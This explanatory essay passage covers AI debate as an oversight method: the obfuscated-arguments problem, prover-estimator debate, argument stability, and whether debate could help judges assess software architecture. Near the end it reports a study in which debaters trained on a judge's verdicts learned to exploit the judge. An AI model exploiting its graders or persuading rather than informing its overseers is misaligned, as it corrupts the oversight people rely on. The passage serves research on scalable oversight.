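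### Long arguments with no visible fault

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could refute Alice's total because he knew which of her two smaller counts was false. Suppose he has good reason to think the total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half. He has to guess which half to challenge, and guess again at each later stage. If one of the two counts is false each time, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Alice can therefore win with a false total, even if she doesn't know where the error is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a long argument leads to a false conclusion but nobody can find the faulty step.

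A defender of a change to a large software system may argue that it is safe because none of the 200 dependencies it affects will cause trouble. A critic thinks each of these claims is 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The critic therefore has good grounds for rejecting the conclusion but no strong objection to any single claim. A judge who picks one claim and checks it will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

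Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the software example, the estimator could answer 99% for each dependency and 13% for the whole. A prover who doesn't know where the fault lies can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong, so a flawed argument can no longer succeed just because it is long.

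An honest debater can provably win under this method without much more computing power than the opponent, if the argument is stable. This means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The argument about 200 dependencies is not stable, so the guarantee would not cover it. If each probability rises from 99% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion jumps from 13% to 82%.

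Other claims about whole systems are more stable. SoftServe's suspect files had more than four times as many defects per change as its other files. This comparison uses totals over hundreds of changes, so a few mistakes in the records would hardly affect it. A critic of a system's architecture may do better to rely on such totals than on a long argument that fails if any step is wrong.

### Flaws spread over a whole system

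Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help people judge work that no program can check automatically, such as research proposals and long-term plans, but they present this as a hypothesis and do not test it. Their experiment, the New York pilots and the study by Carro and colleagues all used questions with known answers, and no judge in them assessed maintainability, architecture or a plan. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied oversight in both debate and war games, but as separate games, so their results do not show whether debate helps anyone judge a war plan.

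Anyone who wanted to use debate to assess a system's architecture would first have to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this on a small sample of cases with known answers. Tests can easily supply those answers when the question is whether a program works. For architecture, the answers would have to come from experts, whose judgments can vary. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. A critic might therefore appear better than the judge only because it shared the tastes of the experts who labelled the sample.

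The judge would also need a claim to check. Anyone can see the six copies of the fee rule, so a critic would help most by stating which future change would cause trouble and how many files a programmer would have to edit to make it.

Scoring only the verdicts would not show whether such a debate had worked as intended, so Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiment. In one trial debate, the critic accepted the most important step without checking it, but a score based on the final number would have counted the debate as a success because the proposer's number was right.

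Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts may learn what persuades that judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 with different results. One found that training with debate made AI systems less likely to exploit flaws in how people or models grade them. In the other, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A judge of software architecture would be easier to exploit, because no test would later expose the mistake.

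AI systems could debate which of two versions of a program will be easier to change, and researchers could then check the judge's verdict against the results of follow-on tasks on both versions. The experiment would need hundreds of attempts for each pair, but it would measure whether a critic can help a judge recognise a flaw that no run of the current program reveals.
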